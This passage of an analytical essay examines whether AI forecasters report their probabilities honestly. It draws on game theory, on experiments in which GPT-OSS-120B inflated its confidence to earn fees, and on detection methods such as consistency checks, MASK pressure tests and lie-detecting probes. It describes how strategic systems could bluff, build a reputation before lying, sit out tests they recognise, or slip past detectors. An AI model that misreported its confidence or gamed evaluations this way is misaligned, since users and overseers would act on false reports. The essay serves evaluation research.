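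The stable outcome lies in between. An enemy tells the truth first two thirds of the time, so after good advice the client's probability that the adviser is not an enemy rises to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3) = 50%. She is then indifferent between following and ignoring the second piece of advice, and follows it 20% of the time. Because she follows it so rarely, an enemy who tells the truth first earns an expected −$1 + 0.2 × $10 = $1, the same as by lying at once, and some enemies therefore reveal themselves early.

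#### Raising the stakes gradually

A client might protect herself by starting with a small stake and raising it slowly. If each stake is less than double the last, an enemy in this example does best to lie immediately, and the client loses only the first dollar.

This works because every honest answer costs the enemy money. The government's forecaster, by contrast, loses nothing by predicting inflation accurately, so it can wait for the largest question before lying. It has a reason to lie sooner only if it doubts that it will still be consulted later. Suppose that a lie would certainly expose it, and that it thinks there is a 90% chance the government will still be consulting it in the next round. It then does best to lie at once if each stake is less than about 11% larger than the last, and to wait if the stakes rise faster than that.

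### Lies that look like honest mistakes

The enemy in that example always knows the answer, so bad advice exposes him, but real advisers also make mistakes. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to advisers whose private information is noisy. These advisers are insiders and market gurus who can profit by moving asset prices with misleading announcements. The noise makes it hard for the public to learn whether an announcement was honest, so opportunists can manipulate prices repeatedly without the public ever fully finding them out.

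Suppose an honest adviser is right 80% of the time. A dishonest adviser has equally good information but says the opposite of what he believes on one call in ten, so he is right 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time. If a client initially thinks there is a 50% chance that her adviser is honest, one wrong call should lower that probability only to 0.20/(0.20 + 0.26) = 43%. Four correct calls in a row would then raise it back above 50%. It would take about 180 calls for the difference between 80% and 74% to equal two standard errors.

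Lies are easier to detect when an adviser has better information. If an honest adviser were right 99% of the time, one who lied on a tenth of his calls would be right only 89% of the time. A single wrong call would lower the probability that an adviser is honest from 50% to about 8%. A deceptive forecaster would therefore be least likely to be caught lying on questions that even skilled forecasters often get wrong.

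Benabou and Laroque conclude that when truthfulness is hard to verify, restrictions on insiders' trading may be necessary to protect the information in prices. Such restrictions remove insiders' financial stake in misleading the public, rather than relying on the public to detect lies. A government could similarly forbid the developer of an AI forecaster from betting on the events the AI predicts, but no trading rule would remove a goal the AI had acquired in training.

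### When reputation keeps a forecaster honest

Reputation can produce honest forecasts even from a forecaster that would lie if it could get away with it. In Sobel's theory, long-term arrangements can make sense without binding contracts because each side may behave well to keep a valuable relationship going.

In the two-stage example, the forecaster is honest as long as the gain from a lie is smaller than the chance of discovery times the value of its future consultations. Suppose each consultation is worth 1 to the forecaster and has a 99% chance of being followed by another. The forecaster can then expect 99 more consultations. With a 5% chance of discovery, it will not tell any lie that gains it less than 0.05 × 99 = 4.95.

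If the chance of another consultation falls to 90%, the forecaster can expect only nine more, and any lie worth more than 0.45 becomes attractive. A system that expects its developer to replace it next month may therefore be less honest than it was a year earlier. An unusually important question can also make lying attractive, even if the expected number of future consultations stays the same.

A known end date seems to create a more serious problem. Suppose everyone knows that a forecaster is strategic and knows which question will be its last. Nobody will believe its last answer, so it has no reason to protect its reputation on the question before that. Nobody will believe that answer either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier question.

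Kreps and Wilson reexamined a game with this structure in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982), adding a small amount of uncertainty about the players' motives. This uncertainty gives a strategic player a reason to imitate a more trustworthy one. If users think the forecaster might be honest, a strategic forecaster can gain by acting as an honest one would, at least until the end of the game approaches.

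A forecaster that is honest only while honesty serves it may be good enough for someone who wants forecasts of next month's inflation. But users can be misled if they treat those forecasts as evidence of what it will do when the stakes are much larger or when it has much less time left to benefit from a good reputation.

### A game in which confidence earns a fee

Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, apply these ideas to AI agents that state how confident they are before a user decides whether to delegate a task. The agent earns a fee whenever the user delegates, even if it then fails. No scoring rule applies to its stated confidence, so only concern for its reputation restrains it. (Arghal and colleagues contrast this with a 2021 model by Guo and Shmaya, in which the adviser's own payoff includes a penalty for miscalibration.)

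The game has two rounds with one task in each. In the team's experiment, a completed task is worth 1 to the user. She can do it herself, which always succeeds and costs her 0.50, or pay the agent 0.10 to try. Delegating is therefore better for her if the agent's chance of success is above 60%.

Tasks are either easy, with an 85% chance of success, or hard, with a 15% chance. The agent knows which kind it has and reports one of those two figures. Honest agents always report the correct one, while strategic agents report whichever earns them the most in fees. Agents also differ in ability, with 80% of tasks being easy for a high-ability agent and 20% for a low-ability one. The user doesn't know her agent's type, and she sees whether it succeeds at a task only if she delegates that task.

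#### Why honest reporting breaks down

Suppose every agent reported honestly and the user knew it. If an agent said 85% and then failed, she would attribute the failure to bad luck, because honest agents with easy tasks fail 15% of the time. A strategic agent with a hard task could therefore say 85%, collect the fee and keep its reputation for honesty. Because that agent would gain by lying, honest reporting by every agent can't be an equilibrium, meaning a situation in which nobody gains by changing their own behavior. Arghal and colleagues prove this for both rounds of the game, setting aside cases in which the report doesn't affect what the agent earns.

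The agent's incentive to bluff on a hard task depends on how much a failure would damage its reputation. Suppose the user normally delegates only after a high report, and would stop trusting the agent after one failure. If the agent gives the first round a weight of δ and the second a weight of 1 − δ, bluffing earns it 0.10δ now. It then fails with probability 0.85, which costs it 0.85 × 0.10 × (1 − δ) in the next round. Bluffing on every hard task pays if

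δ > 0.85(1 − δ)

which means δ above about 0.46. An agent that puts more weight on the future bluffs only some of the time. It doesn't stop altogether, because if strategic agents never bluffed, the user would forgive failures, and bluffing would be free again.

A strategic agent bluffs on every hard task if the user trusts it enough to forgive a failure, however much the agent cares about the future. So besides creating an opportunity for one large lie at the end, a strong reputation makes ordinary lies less risky, because users are more willing to explain failures away.

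A strategic agent can sometimes gain by understating its confidence as well. If the user then does the task herself, she never sees whether the agent would have failed. Arghal and colleagues show that in equilibrium this pays only if she thinks fewer than half of agents are honest. (Scoring a random selection of forecasts, whatever they say, would stop a forecaster from avoiding scrutiny in this way.)

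### A language model in the agent's role

The team then gave the role to GPT-OSS-120B, the OpenAI model that Turtel and colleagues had trained to forecast. In the prompt, they told the model that it was a strategic, high-ability agent and should maximize its total fees over two rounds. They also gave it its actual chance of success on the task, so a false report couldn't be an honest misjudgment. They varied the user's opinion of the agent and the weight on each round, and collected 3,999 valid answers.

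The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks and 98% of the easy ones. It bluffed about 72% of the time in situations where an ideal strategic agent would have bluffed on every hard task.

The model's predictions help to explain its restraint. Before choosing a report, it had to predict its fees under each option. When its predictions favored one report, it chose that report 95% of the time. But it underestimated how readily the user would delegate. Where a high report was certain to win the task, the model's predictions implied a chance of only 68% on average. It also predicted that a failure would damage its reputation even when the user would have forgiven the failure.

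The model responded to the later reward much as the two-stage example suggests. It bluffed about 15 percentage points more often when the first round had 65% of the weight than when it had 5%. Pointing out in the prompt that the current report would also affect the next round reduced bluffing by about 13 points. The model's goal was the same with or without that reminder, so the reduction isn't evidence that the model became more honest.

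The headline figure of 56% also depends on the prompt, and comes from the version that produced the least bluffing. In four other versions that the team compared with the theory, the model bluffed on 62% to 86% of the hard tasks.

#### Questions on which the model had to judge its own chances

In a second experiment, the model had to estimate its own chance of being right. The researchers asked it each multiple-choice mathematics question twice, first plainly and then as part of the game. The table compares 1,088 pairs of answers.

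| Measure | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Share of answers that were right | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Overconfidence (confidence minus accuracy) | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Average confidence when right minus when wrong | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Accuracy when confidence was at least 90% | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The model's overconfidence doubled, mainly because it got more questions wrong in the game. Lower accuracy accounted for 0.061 of the 0.096 increase, while stated confidence rose by only about 3.5 points. The team couldn't identify why accuracy dropped. It still dropped when they changed the length of the game prompt, allowed longer answers, or removed an instruction to reason.

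The loss of discrimination is better evidence of strategic reporting. The gap in confidence between right and wrong answers fell by about half, which made it much harder for a user to tell which answers to trust. In the game, the model stated 100% confidence in 56% of its answers, and nearly all its other confidence levels were also multiples of ten. Where its plainly stated confidence had been below 60%, it reported at least 60% in the game about two thirds of the time. Those plain statements are only a rough guide to its credences, though, because they were overconfident too.

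#### What the bluffing costs a user

Arghal and colleagues used the behavior in the first experiment to calculate how much users would lose, as a share of the benefit of having an honest agent instead of doing every task themselves. A user who took the reports at face value would lose 68% of that benefit. Even a user who knew exactly how often strategic agents bluffed would avoid only 29% of that loss.

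A user who knows how often the agent bluffs still can't tell the easy tasks from the hard ones. If a low-ability strategic agent behaved as the model did, a report of 85% would mean an actual chance of success of about 36%. A user who knew this would do the task herself, but she would then lose the savings from delegating the easy tasks. Correcting the stated probability doesn't recover the information the agent withheld, just as it wouldn't for a forecaster that gives vague forecasts.

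#### A goal that the prompt supplied

The experiment shows that a model with a reason to misreport may do so even when it has the correct probability. It doesn't show that the model would have had such a reason on its own, because the prompt assigned it the goal of earning fees and described it as strategic. A company could give a commercial agent a similar prompt, and the results apply most directly to that case.

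Arghal and colleagues also argue that such a goal can arise without anyone designing it, citing research in which training on human feedback made models manipulative or sycophantic. That is a reason to look for the same behavior in a model without the prompt, but this experiment didn't do so. It also tested only one model, and the agent played only the first round, so nobody observed it building a long record and then exploiting it.

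### Models that could be vague but chose to be clear

A second study, *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026), gives a different picture of how models behave when their interests conflict with a user's. It tested eight models in a game that Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel introduced in 1982. An adviser sees a number between 0 and 1 and sends the user a message about it. The user then chooses a number. She wants to match the true number, but the adviser wants her choice to exceed it by a fixed amount b. Each player's loss is the squared distance between the user's choice and that player's ideal choice.

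If the user took exact figures at face value, an adviser with b = 0.12 would add 0.12 to every number. Once she learned to subtract 0.12, he would have a reason to add more. In equilibrium, he can only be vague. The most informative equilibrium has two messages, "between 0 and 0.26" and "between 0.26 and 1", and the user responds with the midpoints, 0.13 and 0.63.

At the boundary, the adviser has no preference between the two messages. If the true number is 0.26, he would like her to choose 0.38, which is 0.25 away from both midpoints. A smaller conflict allows more precision, and when b is 0.01, the most informative equilibrium has seven intervals.

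The models didn't behave this way on their own. The team varied the size of the conflict and the instructions across 39,569 calls. Under the ordinary instructions, the models typically announced the true number plus b, and telling them to maximize their payoff or to be honest made almost no difference. For example, if the true number was 0.50 and b was 0.12, a model would typically say about 0.62. That report isn't honest in the sense of stating what one believes, but a user who knows the pattern can subtract 0.12 to get the true number.

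None of the eight models adopted the equilibrium unprompted. When the researchers told them how many intervals it had, the four reasoning models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3) gave the strategic answer, a correct interval, in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the size of the conflict. The other four almost never did.

It is less clear whether the successful models worked out the intervals or recalled them, since the formula is standard and probably appears in their training data. In a further test, the researchers gave the models an impossible figure for the number of intervals. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the figure and stated an interval from the correct equilibrium in 9% to 35% of its messages. No other model did so in more than 2% of its messages.

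#### Why their clarity is weak evidence of honesty

The models would have lost points by being vague. The user was a statistical program that learned what each model's messages usually meant. When a model consistently added 0.12, the program corrected for it and chose the true number, which left the adviser with a loss of 0.12² = 0.0144. Using the two vague messages would have given an expected loss of 0.0496, so revealing the number was the better choice for a selfish adviser as well as for an honest one.

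The game also had only one round, so the models could not build a reputation or wait for a later prize. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show what the models would do in settings that reward vagueness.

The two studies are compatible. GPT-OSS-120B misreported when a false report could earn it a fee, and the advisers revealed the truth when hiding it would have lost them points. The researchers set the payoffs in both studies, so neither result shows what goal a model would pursue if nobody gave it one. A model building credibility to pursue an existing long-term goal would also have had good reason to reveal the number.

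## Tests that compare a forecast with what the system believes

Arghal and colleagues could identify their model's false reports because they had told it its actual chance of success. Nobody can tell a system the actual chance of a real event. Checking whether its forecast is honest therefore requires evidence of its credence that doesn't depend on trusting its report. That evidence might come from the pattern of its errors, its answers to other questions, or the computations inside the model. Each source can expose some dishonest systems but would miss others.

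### Sorting errors by whom they help

If a forecaster misreports strategically, its errors should favor its own goals, whereas errors caused by a lack of skill need not favor anyone. So an observer who knows what goals a system might have can sort its resolved forecasts by whether reporting too high or too low a probability would help those goals.

Suppose an observer suspects two systems of favoring an AI company. Each has answered the same 300 questions, 100 in each row of the table. (The data are invented.)

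| Type of question | Share that happened | System A's average forecast | System B's average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A high forecast helps the company (will its product launch on time?) | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| A low forecast helps the company (will a regulator fine it?) | 50% | 58% | 42% |
| The forecast makes no difference to the company | 50% | 58% | 50% |

System A leans toward Yes on every question, which helps the company on launches but hurts it on fines. System B errs in the company's favor on both. B's forecasts average 50% over all 300 questions, exactly the share of events that happened, so someone who looked only at that average would think B was the better forecaster.

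Over the first two rows, A's average error in the company's favor is (8 − 8)/2 = 0 points, and B's is (8 + 8)/2 = 8 points. If the questions are independent, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so luck alone probably doesn't explain B's pattern. Detecting a smaller bias would take many more questions.

The observer should name the suspected interest before looking at the data. Someone who checked an honest system's record against twenty unrelated interests would have about a 60% chance of finding at least one apparent bias of two standard errors or more, in either direction.

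One-sided training data could also produce B's pattern without dishonesty. A dishonest system would pass if it served an interest nobody had thought to check, or if it lied only on questions that haven't resolved.

### Asking with and without a stake

An observer can separate bias from strategy more directly by holding the evidence fixed and changing only what the system could gain. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) suggests that independent evaluators compare an AI system's answers to similar questions with different implications for a topic on which it might have an incentive to mislead people, such as politics or its developer's business. It also suggests measuring how often a system contradicts itself across different audiences.

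For example, a tester could give a system a file on a data center that the system's developer owns and is still under construction, and ask how likely it is to open on time. The tester could say in one version that a small investor will use the answer to decide whether to buy the developer's shares, and in the other that nobody will act on it. An honest system should give the same probability in both. This is safer than changing the owner to a rival, because the owner's name is also evidence, since one company may have a worse record of delays.

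A language model's answers vary from run to run, so the tester has to ask many times. If the answers to each version of the prompt have a standard deviation of 5 points, the tester could run each version 25 times and estimate the difference with a standard error of about 1.4 points. The tester doesn't have to wait for the outcome, so the method works as well for a question about 2050 as for one about next week.

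A 10-point difference would show that at least one of the two answers wasn't the credence the system would have reached from the evidence alone. It would not prove that the system lied, because mentioning a stake might have changed how it reasoned. In the mathematics experiment by Arghal and colleagues, the fee game distorted the model's confidence and also lowered its accuracy.

A dishonest system passes this test if it has the same stake in both versions of the question. Suppose a system wants people to believe that AI is safe, and it is asked how likely an AI system is to cause a serious accident by 2030. A low probability serves that goal whoever reads it, so there may be no way to word the question that removes the stake.

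### Checking whether forecasts fit together

A system that distorts one forecast may leave related forecasts unchanged, so that they contradict each other. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) measure such contradictions by the profit a trader could make from them.

Suppose a forecaster gives both the Democratic and the Republican candidate a 60% chance of winning an election that one of them must win. A trader moves both figures to 50% in a market that pays ln(new probability/old probability) on each question, using the probabilities assigned to the outcome that occurs. If the Democrat wins, the trader gets ln(0.5/0.6) = −0.18 on the Democratic question and ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.22 on the Republican one, for a total of 0.04. The total is the same if the Republican wins, so the trader is certain to profit.

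The largest profit that a trader can guarantee in this way is the arbitrage measure. If a forecaster gives probability a to an event and b to its opposite, the measure is

−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

The measure is zero when a and b add up to 100%. The team counts a forecaster as failing a check when the measure is at least 0.01. For example, a forecaster that gives probabilities of 50% and 60% fails.

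The team applied ten kinds of consistency check to forecasters built on eight language models, the newest from 2024. Less consistent forecasters tended to have worse Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.62 on questions from forecasting platforms and 0.49 on questions generated from news articles. The correlations were strongest, at 0.92 and 0.71, for the check that the chance a forecaster gives to two events both happening equals the chance it gives to the first times the chance it gives to the second given the first.

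Part of the relationship probably reflects general ability, since the models' error rates on a standard test of academic knowledge also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38. A forecaster can also be consistent without being accurate. One that gives 50% for every question passes several of the checks. When Paleka and colleagues made a forecaster more consistent by correcting its answers against each other, its accuracy did not reliably improve.

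A system can lie and still pass all of these tests if it answers every related question as an honest forecaster with different credences would. For example, a system with a credence of 50% for each of two candidates could report 70% and 30%, which also add up to 100%.

Consistency checks can worsen a lying system's expected score when some of the related questions will be scored. Suppose an event in 2045 can happen only if governments sign a treaty by the end of 2027. A system has a credence of 50% that they will sign it and 40% that the event will happen if they do, so its credence in the event is 20%. If it reports 5% for the event but reports the other two credences truthfully, it fails the check. It could pass by also lowering its treaty forecast to 12.5%, but this would worsen its expected Brier score on the treaty question by 0.375², or about 0.14.

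But it is easier for the system to forecast the treaty honestly and lower its forecast for the event given the treaty from 40% to 10%. All three forecasts are then consistent with each other, and nobody can score the false ones for years.

### Asking neutrally, then applying pressure

Other researchers ask a model what it believes when it has no obvious reason to lie, and then give it a reason to. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,500 test cases of this kind, each about a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%.

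The team first gives the model a prompt that creates a reason to say something false. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of pressure in the benchmark, including requests to invent statistics, to continue a draft that contains falsehoods, and to stand by an earlier false statement. The team then asks about the same fact neutrally three times, and adds two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. The model lies if its answer under pressure contradicts that belief, and it is inaccurate if the belief is wrong.

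The team lists lying rates for ten leading models, from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those that took more computing power to train tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of +0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The scoring may explain part of the negative correlation, because a model can't count as lying when it has no consistent belief. Larger models gave consistent answers more often, so more of their answers could count as lies.

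GPT-4o's own answers give the method some support. When the team removed the pressure and asked the model whether its earlier statement had been true, its answers agreed with the benchmark's result in 83.6% of cases.

#### Results from 2026

Later results are mixed on whether honesty falls as models improve. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's test results, gives MASK honesty scores of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview and 90.3% for the less capable Opus 4.6. But Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1 reported that the model was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often followed instructions to state things it knew to be false if it judged them to be fairly harmless. To that extent, such tests measure obedience as well as a tendency to deceive.

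*Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a preview of one person's project, reports that two of seven newer models were both accurate and unusually honest, while most of the others fit the old pattern. The preview gives no figures, so this is weak evidence. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarizes a study that used the same approach and found that honesty varied even among models of similar size and accuracy.

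Tests that define honesty in other ways also separate it from ability. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), which evaluated models for use by the Dutch government, gave GPT-5 the highest score for factuality (0.76) and the lowest for honesty (0.14), although the two scores had a weak positive relationship across all the models. In *K-Bench* (2026), which uses real scientific requests, graders flagged overclaiming in 9.7% of assessments of GPT-5.6 Luna and 32.6% of those of Claude Opus 5, though the two had nearly equal overall scores. The graders didn't establish what the models believed, so some of the overclaiming may have been carelessness.

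#### What a good score leaves open

A good score under one kind of pressure may not carry over to another. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives GPT-OSS-120B an honesty score of 88.3% on MASK, compared with about 45% for most of the other models tested. The same model often bluffed when Arghal and colleagues told it to maximize its fees.

A tester could apply the method to forecasts by comparing the probability a model gives when asked neutrally with the one it gives under pressure, treating the neutral answer as its credence. A model with a goal of its own could defeat this test by giving the same false probability both times, and would be scored as honest. Ren and colleagues also count only explicit falsehoods as lies, so a forecaster that gave vague answers to hide what it knew would pass.

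### Reading the model's internal state

A language model turns text into lists of numbers, called activations, before it produces each word. Researchers can train a probe, usually a simple formula, to estimate from these numbers whether the model is lying. A probe could reveal a false report even if all the model's answers were consistent. The method requires access to the model's internals and known lies to train the probe on.

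Most known lies come from models that people instructed to lie. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), for example, labels an answer a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and got a question wrong that it otherwise gets right. A strategic forecaster would lie without such instructions, so a probe would have to detect a kind of lie it wasn't trained on.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested whether lie detectors can do this. They prompted 31 models to lie about trivia and also trained models to hide something without being prompted. One of these trained models treated every user as female but denied knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate a sentence into French, it chose feminine word endings, which suggests that it held the belief it denied.

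The table gives median balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector identifies and the share of honest answers it labels honest. Guessing would score 0.50.

| Detector | Lies on instruction | Lies learned in training |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the model's reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using the model's yes-or-no replies to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

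The first probe's result is partly due to the choice of threshold. The probe still scored a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest answer about 75% of the time, but the threshold that the team had set on ordinary text no longer separated lies from honest answers. An auditor with examples of a system's lies could choose a better threshold, but would already know that the system lied.

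A fourth detector, a separate language model that read the first model's written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained models. This score is partly a result of how the team selected cases, because they kept only those where the reasoning showed the hidden belief. The method may also become less reliable. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 to be among the best models it had tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

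Suppose a detector catches 65% of lies and clears 65% of honest answers. An observer who thinks there is a 50% chance that an answer is honest should raise that to 65% if the detector clears it. This is modest evidence, but a good forecasting record provides none if strategic systems don't distort their scored forecasts.

Other studies report similar limits. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compared eight probes that differed mainly in their training data, and found that a probe trained on bare factual statements could perform poorly on conversations. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes a model that researchers trained to evade their detector, and recommends using the detector only alongside other checks.

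Measuring how good a detector is is also hard, because researchers need a model that believes the opposite of what it says, and showing that it does is itself a form of lie detection. Cooney and colleagues point out that researchers can therefore test detectors only on lies that some other method can already expose. Their experiments also used plain statements of fact. A system that reports 20% when its credence is 30% hasn't said anything plainly false, and its internal state may look much more like honesty.

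### When a system recognizes the test

A system that recognizes a test can answer honestly during it and lie elsewhere. Suppose a system would lie on 30% of the questions it thought were real, but recognizes 95% of test questions and always answers those honestly. In a test of 1,000 questions, it would lie on about 15, compared with about 300 if it recognized none of them.

Ren and colleagues tried to make their test less obvious by avoiding unrealistic details and placeholder names such as John Doe. Testers can also put paired or logically related questions in separate conversations, so that each looks like an ordinary request. Sorting past errors by interest needs no special questions, although a system may still be able to tell which of its forecasts will resolve soon. An internal lie detector can't solve this problem by itself, because if the system is honest during the test, there is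 no lie to detect. Auditors would have to run the detector while people use the system for real decisions.

Large, unusual questions are the hardest to imitate in a test. Forethought proposes training AI systems to mislead people as subtly as possible and seeing whether the people they advise notice. It argues that if the advice leads to terrible forecasts, people should assume that a scheming AI could mislead them about the long term, and probably also about the short term in situations it can recognize as rare and important.

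Tests could still deter a system from lying if it isn't sure whether a question is real. Suppose it would gain 100 points from a successful lie on the real question and lose 50 if caught lying in a test. It would then expect to gain from lying only if it thought the chance that the question was real was above one third. Three convincing tests for every real question would therefore be enough to deter it, if the testers could always recognize a lie. They might be able to do so if they invented the case and supplied all the evidence themselves. But a real decision about whether to deploy a powerful AI system would probably come with months of documents, meetings and news coverage, which would be very difficult to fake.
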